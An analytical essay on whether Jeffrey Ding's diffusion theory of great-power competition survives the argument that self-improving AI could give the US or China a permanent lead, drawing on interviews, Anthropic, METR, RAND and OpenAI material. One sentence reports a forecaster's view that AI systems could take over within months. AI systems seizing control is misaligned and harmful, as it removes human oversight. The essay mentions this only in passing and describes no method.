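# Jeffrey Ding on whether his diffusion theory holds for transformative AI and AGI

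## Ding's diffusion theory and the objection from AGI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how new technologies shift power between states. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the year's best book in international relations. In it, he argues that a great power gains from a major technology by spreading it through its economy, not by inventing it first.

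Ding applies this argument to the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Some people in AI laboratories and in the US national security world object that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may win permanently. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution or more. Ding studied industrial revolutions, so his theory applies most directly to the lower end of that range. It is less clear whether it applies to AI that could change how people invent and spread technologies.

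### How diffusion produces power

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which firms can use and improve across most of an economy. He told The Wire China that three features identify such a technology. It has room for continual improvement, it has uses in many industries, and it brings its full benefits only once those industries have changed to accommodate it. In a 2024 podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he illustrated the need for such changes with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, but gained little. The gains came when they rebuilt the factory floor so that each machine drew its own power.

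Ding's causal chain begins with a new general-purpose technology, which several countries can build because no one country can monopolize innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI. The countries then differ in how well they adapt it to ordinary industries. Wealth, competition and common technical standards all affect this, but Ding puts most weight on how many ordinary engineers a country trains. An engineering discipline turns scattered know-how into standard methods, which let a firm without exceptional talent adopt the technology. The country with the widest base of such engineers spreads the technology furthest, and its productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades. It becomes the leading economy, then uses its wealth to gain military and diplomatic power.

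In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the Oxford thesis that became the book, Ding (2021) estimated that earlier leaders had waited at least four decades for the productivity benefits of a general-purpose technology. Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, he expected AI's gestation period to last until around the 2050s and thought its main benefits were unlikely before 2030.

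Ding argues against an older account called leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, collecting monopoly profits while its lead lasts and reinvesting them. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) describes how common this thinking was in Washington in the 1980s, when policymakers feared that Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy.

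Ding claims less than the title of his book might suggest. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels trade-policy institute, he said he was asking how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did, and was not offering an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding argues that Britain's advantage in the first industrial revolution (1760 to 1840) was the average technical literacy of its mechanics. Many of them took night classes at mechanics' institutes and learned to fit iron machinery to one trade after another. The usual story features James Watt and the cotton mills, but Ding says France was producing many of the major inventions too. He uses the case to argue that a country can pull ahead without being the only source of major inventions.

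In the second industrial revolution (1870 to 1914), the United States overtook Britain although it was well behind the scientific frontier. Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for doctorates. The United States was better at training large numbers of mechanical engineers and at spreading the manufacture of interchangeable parts from firearms to sewing machines and bicycles. Ding concludes that a country can overtake its economic rivals while relying on science developed elsewhere.

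The two theories predict different outcomes for Japan's challenge to the United States between 1960 and the turn of the century. Japanese firms came to lead the fast-growing industries, so under leading-sector theory Japan should have become the leading economy. Ding said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Japan reached about 90 percent of the US level of total factor productivity (roughly, how much an economy produces from its labour and capital) and then stalled. It had fallen behind in adopting computers across the rest of its economy, partly because its universities trained too few software engineers and its immigration rules kept foreign ones out.

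*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews, includes conflicting views on Japan. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen thought the Japanese case strongly supported Ding, because leading-sector theory had predicted a power transition that never came. David Kang thought Japan was never likely to catch up, given its much smaller population and its governments' failure to carry out economic reforms. Ding replied that the challenge was real, since in the first half of the 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of the US figure and its GDP per head about 85 percent. That answers Kang's point about size but hardly addresses his point about reform, and Ding himself had told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. The history probably supports Ding's theory more as a tendency than as a law.

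### China's diffusion deficit

Ding separates a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce new advances, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and use them widely. He says a country has a diffusion deficit when its innovation capacity far exceeds its diffusion capacity. His historical example is the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite and by 1970 led the world in research spending as a share of national product. But its planned economy could not get the results into everyday use.

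He thinks China has a milder form of the same problem. He sorted the indicators in global science and technology indexes into measures of innovation, such as the research budgets of a country's top three firms, and measures of diffusion, such as the adoption of cloud computing. China ranked around the top ten in the world on innovation and in the forties on diffusion. He also counted the universities that could train an AI engineer, using a deliberately low bar of at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020 to 2021, he found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding adds that US firms' average rate of cloud adoption in 2018 was over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate.

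The exact numbers deserve some caution. In the ChinaTalk interview, recorded in 2023, Ding put the university count at roughly 400 to 100, a US lead of four to one instead of more than five to one. More importantly, the university and cloud figures predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They describe how well China had absorbed earlier digital technology, and Ding infers from this how well it will absorb AI. He grants that China has spread some things very fast, such as high-speed rail and mobile payments, but he regards these as exceptions.

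### The objection

In the New Bazaar interview, released on 19 December 2024, Ding told the host, Cardiff Garcia, that his work had met some resistance from the US national security community. Their main counterargument, he said, was that AI differs from past general-purpose technologies. In the scenario he attributed to them, AI systems get better at building AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and capability rises very steeply within months or a few years (a fast takeoff). Then, in Ding's words, "you have an army of a hundred million programmers" who can carry out cyberattacks and help to win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can dominate all rivals and they cannot recover. Ding conceded that this "deviates pretty greatly" from his own picture.

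Someone can raise this objection and still accept everything Ding says about Britain, the United States and Japan. They would argue that his chain holds only while people do the inventing and adapting, and from there argue in three steps that there will be a permanent winner.

- **One country breaks away in capability.** Ding assumes that several countries can build a general-purpose technology at about the same time. If AI does the research that improves AI, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing.
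- **The lead turns quickly into economic power.** Ding's decades of delay are the time it takes to train engineers and reorganise firms. AI that does an engineer's work could supply the missing engineers by copying itself. Wei and Solingen put a version of this to Ding in the roundtable, asking whether AI might be a special case because "its own self-replication" would drive its diffusion.
- **The lead gives a sudden military advantage.** In Ding's chain, military strength arrives last, after a long period of superior growth. A country that could disable its rival's defences with AI would not have to wait for the growth.

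The objection depends largely on whether any country can break away from the others. If none can, AI might still spread faster than electricity did, but it would spread in several countries at once, and they would still be competing over diffusion. If one country does break away and stays ahead, the case against Ding needs only one of the other two steps to hold. The country could win by growing too fast for anyone to follow, or by force before the growth arrives. RAND describes the same divide from the rivals' perspective. On one view, they can invest, imitate and reallocate resources, so early advantages erode and only the speed of that erosion is uncertain. On the other, AGI could let the leader entrench its position permanently.

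### The outside view

Ding defended his method to Garcia without claiming that his critics were wrong. He put no probability on either outcome and said, "We're all just kind of monkeys throwing darts at the wall." His method is to ask what AI most resembles, which he thinks is a general-purpose technology, and then look at how past competition over such technologies went. This is the outside view, a term Ding takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for forecasting from the record of similar past cases. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, as people in the AI laboratories do when they extrapolate from what they see each day.

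He was more explicit in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a podcast from about April 2025. He began by saying "I am not a technical expert", and called it "completely valid" for Dario Amodei or Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic to reason from the inside. His complaint was that people overrate what is new because they like to believe that they live at the hinge of history. He said that talk of an army of software programmers setting off an intelligence explosion would have sounded normal at the height of the computer revolution, yet the gains from computers took years to appear in the productivity statistics.

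This warning is reasonable, but it does not answer the main objection. An outside view depends on choosing comparable cases, and the critics argue that AI is not comparable to these. Ding's evidence for the comparison is mostly about breadth. Patents that cite machine learning come from a wider range of fields than patents that cite biotechnology, and employers in many industries advertise for AI skills. Few people who expect a fast takeoff would deny any of that. They argue that AI will advance quickly and take over its own research, and none of the three industrial revolutions included a technology that did this.

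Ding's examples of failed forecasts can also be used both for and against his view. In the thesis he recalls the excitement over nanotechnology around 2000, which faded. But he also cites a 32-volume study of the future of aviation from 1945, in which experts underestimated progress, missing human spaceflight and the intercontinental missile, both less than twenty years away. If forecasting is as unreliable as Ding believes, his own date in the 2050s is no more reliable than his critics' dates.

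Ding told the Future of Life Institute that he always calls AI "potentially" the next general-purpose technology, that another pathway is possible and that he might be wrong. He favours preparing for worst cases and taking safety measures that would help on any pathway. He had already told ChinaTalk that his multi-decade predictions might be "a bit outdated" for software. But he also told the Future of Life Institute that he thought it "fairly unlikely" that a small lead would become one that no other country could close. He was still making the case for diffusion that December on Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Early the next year, he spoke of a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades in a South China Morning Post interview, which Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) reposted.

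### The objection and the 2024 book

In the passages that reviewers have quoted from his book, Ding answers the AGI objection indirectly at most. He acknowledges "the speculative nature of technological forecasting" at the start of the AI chapter, and he says the book explains why he calls AI only a potential general-purpose technology. Otherwise, he applies his diffusion theory to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes his claim that the outcome between the United States and China depends on their relative success in diffusing AI "throughout their economies over many decades".

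The thesis shows that Ding worked out that timeline with one objection in mind, that AI would be adopted quickly. He considers the possibility that all technologies now spread faster than they used to, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee's argument that digital algorithms spread more easily than machines. He answers that AI faces familiar bottlenecks in computing resources, training and the reorganisation of business. This answer does not address AI that improves itself.

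He almost certainly knew of that case. He wrote the thesis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in it he thanks Eric Drexler. He still prefers Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many specialised services to that of one all-powerful agent. Yet when Wei and Solingen asked him in October 2025 whether AI was a special case, his published reply discussed institutions, Japan and the book's use to policymakers, but did not address their question. He wrote at the end that, after the better part of seven years on the subject, he feared his thinking had "calcified too much" to give the reviewers' questions the freshness they deserved.

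## Whether one country could break away in AI capability

The argument that one country could break away depends on a feedback loop. A laboratory with slightly better AI than its rivals uses that AI to write code, choose experiments and analyse results. This speeds up its research, so its next system arrives sooner and speeds up the research again. A rival with weaker AI gets a smaller boost, so by the time it matches the leader's original system, the leader is further ahead than it was at the start.

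The term "recursive self-improvement" is used loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, apply it to practices ranging from modest ones, such as a model revising its own answers or training on data it has generated, to AI systems conducting AI research. Only AI that conducts research could produce the runaway lead that Ding's critics have in mind.

Even then, faster research alone does not put the rival further behind in time. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, and each doubles its pace on reaching a certain level of AI. In the six months after the leader speeds up, its advantage grows from six months' progress at the old pace to twelve months'. Then the follower doubles its pace too, and the advantage stops growing. To keep increasing its advantage, the leader needs something that the follower will not get on reaching the same level,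 such as much more computing power or a research method that stays secret. A constant lag could still be dangerous, because if the pace kept rising, six months might eventually separate very different levels of capability.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought computing power would determine whether one country could break away. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", but he said it was unclear whether this situation would last.

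### Anthropic's 2028 paper

Anthropic made the argument more confidently in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find more ways to get better models from the same chips. This feedback loop strengthens as models do more of the research. Anthropic concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead".

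The American advantage in computing power is large. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, under tighter export controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

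Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, the US government has cut off Chinese laboratories' remaining access to American chips and models, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. In the second, the government has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

So Anthropic itself can imagine transformative AI without a breakaway. The large lead in its scenario depends on government policy as well as on AI that improves AI, and even then China reaches the same capabilities a year or two later. The company also warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first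 but calls it insufficient, since China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Ding could agree with much of that, but he disputes how soon Anthropic expects it to happen.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Ding said on the Future of Life Institute podcast, released on 25 April 2025, that fast-takeoff scenarios assumed "seamless" recursive improvement. He thought this made sense "in Google Docs and in speculation" but looked unlikely once one asked for empirical evidence. His demand for evidence was fair at the time, though new evidence could meet it.

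Ding returned to the subject on 26 May 2026 in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, issue 360 of his newsletter ChinAI. He compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and went through seven assumptions that he considered unfounded. He conceded that AI "could be different" from earlier general-purpose technologies, "especially if recursive self-improvement accelerates capabilities development and diffusion". He then answered with an example of how slowly organisations adapt to AI, which concerns adoption and leaves the question of capability open. The seven assumptions do not include the claim that an advantage in computing power compounds. One reader commented that, apart from a single sentence, Ding had dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, and called this "an analytical mistake". That is a little harsh, but the reader had identified the gap in the piece.

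METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provided some of the evidence Ding had asked for. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

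Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

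The estimate is rough. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Still, recursive improvement is now hard to dismiss as only speculation. The loop is partial because people still run the research at Anthropic, but AI already seems to be doing a good deal to speed up that research.

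METR measured how fast one company is progressing, though, not how far it is ahead of others. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would gain the equivalent of almost eleven months of progress at the old rate each year on a rival that had not sped up. But its rivals use AI in their research too. Simon Willison (2026) points to OpenAI's own account of how coding agents have changed its researchers' daily work. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, either because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Neither explanation shows how fast Chinese labs are progressing.

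Ding's most recent known comments on recursive self-improvement date from May 2026, before METR's estimate, so they don't show whether he has since changed his mind.

### AGI "two years away"

When people say AGI is imminent, Ding's favourite reply is that he has heard it before. He first gave this reply to Amodei's essay in February 2025, as he recalled about a year later in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. He wrote that people had consistently told him AGI was two years off since he began working on AI governance in 2017. He called it the Bruno Caboclo of technologies, after a Brazilian basketball player, "always two years away from being two years away". He also noted that the *AI 2027* forecasters, known for their fast-takeoff scenario, had delayed their median date for superintelligence to 2034.

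In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, from around the end of January 2026, Ding called the missed dates a reason to "update more towards" his diffusion view, but added that forecasting technology is very difficult. In May he asked why Amodei's 2026 had become Anthropic's 2028. The slip may be smaller than he suggests. Amodei had written 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, so arrival in 2027 would fit both forecasts.

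The *AI 2027* forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, have since reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. After METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

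Other forecasters disagree widely. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's findings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, but many people remain sceptical.

The forecast that Ding cited in January therefore no longer supports him. But the specialists moved their dates by years, first one way and then the other, within about twelve months, which supports his complaint that nobody forecasts this well. His joke is limited as an argument against a breakaway because it concerns only when very capable AI will arrive, and the loop could work just as well in 2040 as in 2027. A late arrival would help Ding's case mainly by giving China time to build its own chips, which would reduce the United States' advantage at the start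 of the critical period.

### Many services or a few general models

Ding told the Future of Life Institute that he expected AI development to be dispersed, partly because he pictures AGI differently than the AI companies do. He does not expect Anthropic or Google DeepMind to suddenly discover one day that they have a superintelligent agent. In Drexler's comprehensive AI services model, companies specialise because customers will pay for superhuman systems that do narrow tasks. Ding compared this to an app store. One country might make the best system for one task while another led in a different task.

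The host, Gus Docker, objected that companies were already releasing general tools, which could draw a picture, write up notes or plan a holiday. Ding called this a good counterpoint, but thought a chatbot was one more service, an office assistant. He said a factory would still want a dedicated system to inspect its products, and you probably wouldn't use Gemini to drive a car. Docker asked whether the services model would still hold if chatbots came to write scientific papers and plan drug development. "Maybe," Ding said. He gave the example of Perplexity, a search company that builds its product on models from several developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek.

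AI has moved in Docker's direction since then. Anthropic reports that its Claude models are speeding up work in protein design and analytical chemistry. Firefox's developers, using another Claude model, Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Claude models are also helping Anthropic's researchers build the next Claude models. Specialised products still exist, as Ding expected, but many are built on a few general models.

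A breakaway would happen in the laboratories that develop the models, and his Perplexity example does not show that this work is dispersed. Thousands of companies in every country could build services on models from a handful of laboratories. Drexler's picture also allows for recursive self-improvement, because he treated AI research as a set of tasks that AI services could automate without a single all-powerful agent. Ding's better point is that the models are partly interchangeable. He wrote in ChinAI that by 2026 Perplexity was offering its subscribers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. An American company would be unlikely to do that if the Chinese models were hopelessly behind.

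### Whether rivals could keep up

Ding bases his historical argument against a breakaway on parallel invention. Inventors in several countries developed the electric dynamo at about the same time, he told the Future of Life Institute, and he expects the same of AI. If one country has a data centre full of geniuses, "other countries are also going to have their geniuses". He cited OECD research showing that leading firms in a second country now take less time to adopt an innovation from the first. He also said that Chinese researchers follow American work closely, and that the Chinese technology accounts he reads on WeChat report daily on each new development at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

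The available estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models mostly support Ding's view. In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to US models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead as "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Anthropic favours tighter controls on China and has no obvious reason to play down the danger of China falling behind or catching up, so neither estimate should be relied on too heavily. The two estimates also measure different things, but they provide no evidence that the gap grew much in those sixteen months, even though the Chinese laboratories had far less computing power throughout.

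The May comparison does not show what has happened since. In refining their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If they are right, the comparison predates most of the speedup that is supposed to widen the gap. Laboratories also have unreleased models, and a comparison of public models misses any lead these provide.

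The dynamo is also an imperfect comparison because its inventors could work independently, whereas Anthropic attributes China's success in staying close largely to American technology. It says Chinese laboratories smuggle in chips, rent them in data centres abroad, and train their own models on answers from American ones, a practice called distillation. Ding objected in ChinAI that broad measures against distillation could hurt American developers, and that Anthropic was an odd company to complain, having settled a piracy case for $1.5 billion. He did not offer evidence that Chinese laboratories could keep up without distillation. If Anthropic is right, cutting off China's access to American technology could widen the gap.

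A leading country may find it hard to stop others from catching up. Lifland and colleagues, who expect an intelligence explosion sooner than almost anyone else, think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that surpasses human researchers, and perhaps the finished model too. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would run fewer copies and fewer experiments, so theft might not bring parity, but it would make a lead hard to hold through secrecy alone. Chinese developers may also succeed with a different approach. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says the gap could soon widen rapidly on the American approach, but it also describes Chinese work on machine self-improvement based on a different theory of how intelligence works. It is unknown whether that work will produce anything competitive.

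Still, secrecy is becoming more important. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese researchers can read everything American laboratories publish and still miss the methods that now matter most. The leading laboratories could go further and keep their best models for their own research. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now use American models to speed up their own AI research, so each public release gives them some of the same speed-up. Keeping the models in-house would stop that, but the leading laboratories would lose revenue that pays for their chips, and businesses in their own country would have to use weaker AI.

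## Whether a lead in AI would quickly become economic power

Ding argues that a country that pulled ahead in AI would still have to put it to use before it grew richer. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker asked him about a scenario in which an American company's AI improves itself until it becomes what Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", able to invent new technology on its own. Ding answered that people who describe this scenario stop once the geniuses have had their ideas. "That's where my story starts," he said. Firms across the economy would still have to turn those ideas into something useful, he argued, and many would not be ready. He expected this process to be "a lot more jagged, a lot more troublesome" than people in AI companies believe, or want others to believe.

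The industrial revolutions Ding studies support him here, since neither Britain nor the United States pulled ahead by having more geniuses. But in those cases a few geniuses could not replace many ordinary engineers, just as one brilliant German chemist could not do the work of ten thousand mechanics. A company that can run a million copies of an AI genius could assign most of them to ordinary engineering, such as adapting software for a dairy or a parts supplier. Ding's reply therefore works only if something besides a shortage of talent holds firms back.

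### What slows firms down

The obstacle Ding mentions most often is reorganisation. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they changed the layout of their factories, and he expects AI to demand similar changes. In the interview that Climateer Investing reposted, he said that electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, but there he attributed the delay to the need to invent complementary technologies such as the steam turbine. AI might affect these two delays very differently. A country of geniuses could presumably invent such technologies sooner, but it would have a harder time persuading factory owners to tear out machinery that still worked.

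Ding also expects firms to lack skills. In an interview UBS published in June 2026, he said he looks at how many people can do good-enough AI engineering. His example was a developer who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data and show how a company might use it in its work. Coding agents are getting good at this kind of task, so the shortage may be easing. Ding partly anticipated this in 2024, when he told The New Bazaar that adopting AI might be more of an "effective communication exercise" and might call for creativity or knowledge of the humanities. If so, the number of universities that can train AI engineers is a weaker guide to which country will adopt AI fastest.

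In the same interview he said that even if AI were improving itself, there would be delays because people would still have to deploy and monitor the systems.

Docker pointed out that a company can offer a new AI model to its customers almost at once, whereas a new machine needs factories to build it. Ding agreed, calling the speed at which people can share code "a huge difference" from electrification, which had to wait for generating stations and transmission lines. He added that AI still needs hardware, including chips that let a phone or tablet run a fairly large model. This is a substantial concession, because if a firm can have the best AI on the day of its release, Ding's argument depends mostly on what happens inside the firm afterwards.

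Ding's precedent is the computer, which firms bought well before they got much out of it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation economists now call the Solow paradox. Productivity eventually rose, after firms had changed their practices and workers had learned new skills. *Last but Not Least* (2024), by Berlingieri and colleagues, similarly suggests that more recent digital technologies may spread more slowly because firms have to invest in new business processes as well as in the technology. But AI might do some of the work of redesigning the office and training the staff, which a computer in 1987 could not do.

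### Whether technologies spread more slowly within countries

Ding told the Future of Life Institute that technologies now take longer to spread from a country's leading firms to the rest of its economy, which strengthens his argument. He credited this finding to "Andrews et al.," the same OECD research he cited on how fast innovations cross borders.

The evidence does not quite show that. The paper appears to be *Frontier Firms, Technology Diffusion and Public Policy*, by Dan Andrews and two colleagues, which cites the economists Comin and Mestieri for the findings. The final version of their study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The average was 130 years for mechanical spindles, 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for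 the internet, so Ding is right that new technologies cross borders faster.

The relevant measure for the second half of his claim is how intensively a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the country's income. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and that the gap was wider for newer technologies. This comparison does not show how many years a technology takes to get from a country's best firms to its worst. Because they measured intensity against the Western average, their figures also could not reveal a slowdown that all the Western countries shared.

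The finding may also help Ding's case because China is outside the Western group, and a country that gets new technologies sooner but uses them less closely resembles one with a diffusion deficit.

Later work by the OECD team comes closer to what he said. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) found that since the late 1990s the most productive firms had continued to improve, by 2.8 percent a year in manufacturing, while the others had not. The OECD's *The best versus the rest* adds that the gap widened most in sectors where governments had done least to promote competition, so bad policy may be part of the cause. Productivity is an indirect measure of diffusion, and a firm can fall behind its best competitors while using the same technology. Ding's claim that diffusion within countries has slowed is plausible, but these studies do not establish it.

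### If AI speeds up its own adoption

A made-up example, not Ding's, shows why the pace of adoption matters. Country A gets powerful AI a year before country B. A spreads it to another 5 percent of its economy each year, and B to another 10 percent. B catches up in year 2 and then moves ahead, as Ding's theory would predict. But if AI helps A's firms adopt AI, and A's pace rises to 20 percent a year, AI reaches all of A's economy in year 5, when it has reached only 40 percent of B's.

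| Yearly pace of adoption | A finishes | B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| A 5 percent, B 10 percent | Year 20 | Year 11 |
| A 20 percent, B 10 percent | Year 5 | Year 11 |
| A 20 percent, B 20 percent | Year 5 | Year 6 |

The dispute is therefore over whether AI speeds up its own adoption. In the last row, B may get the same boost as A, because it gets the same AI a year later. A's early start gives it a long advantage only if AI speeds up adoption much more in A than in B.

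Ding also does not see the United States as a country that invents first and adopts slowly. He told UBS that it had "a much larger margin to fail" than China, whose companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. If AI did speed up its own adoption, it could well widen the American advantage he already expects. He disagrees with the critics about how soon that advantage would appear and whether it could become permanent.

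In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) gives the most developed model of how a lead in AI could quickly become economic power. In the model, a leader and a follower differ mainly in the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. These differences, along with differences in other capital, determine the gap in income.

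The leader's advantage can reinforce itself in three ways. Better AI can help to build still better AI. Wider deployment can produce experience that improves the AI, which encourages still wider deployment. The leader can spend its extra income on hardware, deploy more AI and earn more. Meanwhile, the follower imitates and invests, which tends to shrink each gap.

The mathematics is simplest when hardware is plentiful and any initial head start is over. In slightly simplified notation, the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* change each year as follows:

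- change in *x* = *βz* − *px*
- change in *z* = *ρx* − *qz*

*β* is how strongly deployment improves the technology, *ρ* is how strongly better technology speeds up deployment, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which the two gaps fade. Even if both gaps would fade by themselves, they grow without limit when *βρ* is greater than *pq*. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the gaps fade at about 20 percent a year but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. That makes *βρ* 0.81 and *pq* about 0.04, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead even though AI is not improving itself. In another, the gaps fade at 25 percent a year, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. That makes *βρ* 0.005 and *pq* 0.0625, so the follower catches up. If AI research improves itself, *p* becomes negative and the leader always keeps pulling further ahead in this version of the model.

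Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and most other values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader had 100 times the follower's income by year 20 in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. That requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs the leader kept pulling away, but by year 20 it was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

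These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Self-reinforcing AI research was present in 96 percent of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, but the chosen ranges put it in about five-eighths of all runs. By rough arithmetic, nearly four-fifths of the runs with self-reinforcing research reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of those without it. The model's results therefore suggest that deployment and investment alone would seldom produce overwhelming dominance within twenty years. Self-reinforcing research could do so much more easily, and the widening gap would also be harder to stop. Once the leader was five times richer, a strong effort to restrict its chips and slow its research prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12 percent of the runs with it.

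Sytsma's model also assumes some things that Ding disputes, including that AI can fully replace human labour and that it works reliably. Sytsma concludes in an appendix, however, that relaxing the first assumption would not necessarily prevent a runaway lead. The value of *ρ* is central to the disagreement with Ding, and Sytsma draws it from between 0 and 1 because there is no historical evidence to narrow the range. The leader also starts level or ahead in deployment, so the follower can catch up but never overtake. The model therefore excludes the case of a country that invents first but adopts badly, as Ding thinks the Soviet Union did.

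### Early evidence from OpenAI

Ding and his critics can both find support in an experiment at OpenAI. In issue 360 of ChinAI, he described OpenAI's "harness engineering", in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. They instead had to learn to design working environments and feedback loops for AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Ding argued that if a team of three had to adjust this much, a whole economy or military would take a long time to adapt. He suggested that transformative AI might affect national power "ten years from now or later", which is still sooner than the 2050s date in his thesis.

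OpenAI's own account is more encouraging. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines of code in five months for a product that hundreds of OpenAI's staff have used. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken the team about ten times as long.

The Friday clean-ups did not last either. The engineers wrote their standards down as rules and had agents find violations and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. As the agents produced more code, the engineers could not check it fast enough, so they gave the agents the means to test the product and handed almost all code review to other agents.

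Ding is right that the team had to reorganise, but he leaves out that AI took over much of the extra work within months. However, few firms are in this team's position. It belonged to the company that makes the agent and started with no old software to work around. Lopopolo warns that others should not expect the same results without similar investment, "at least, not yet", and he does not know how well such software will hold together over the years.

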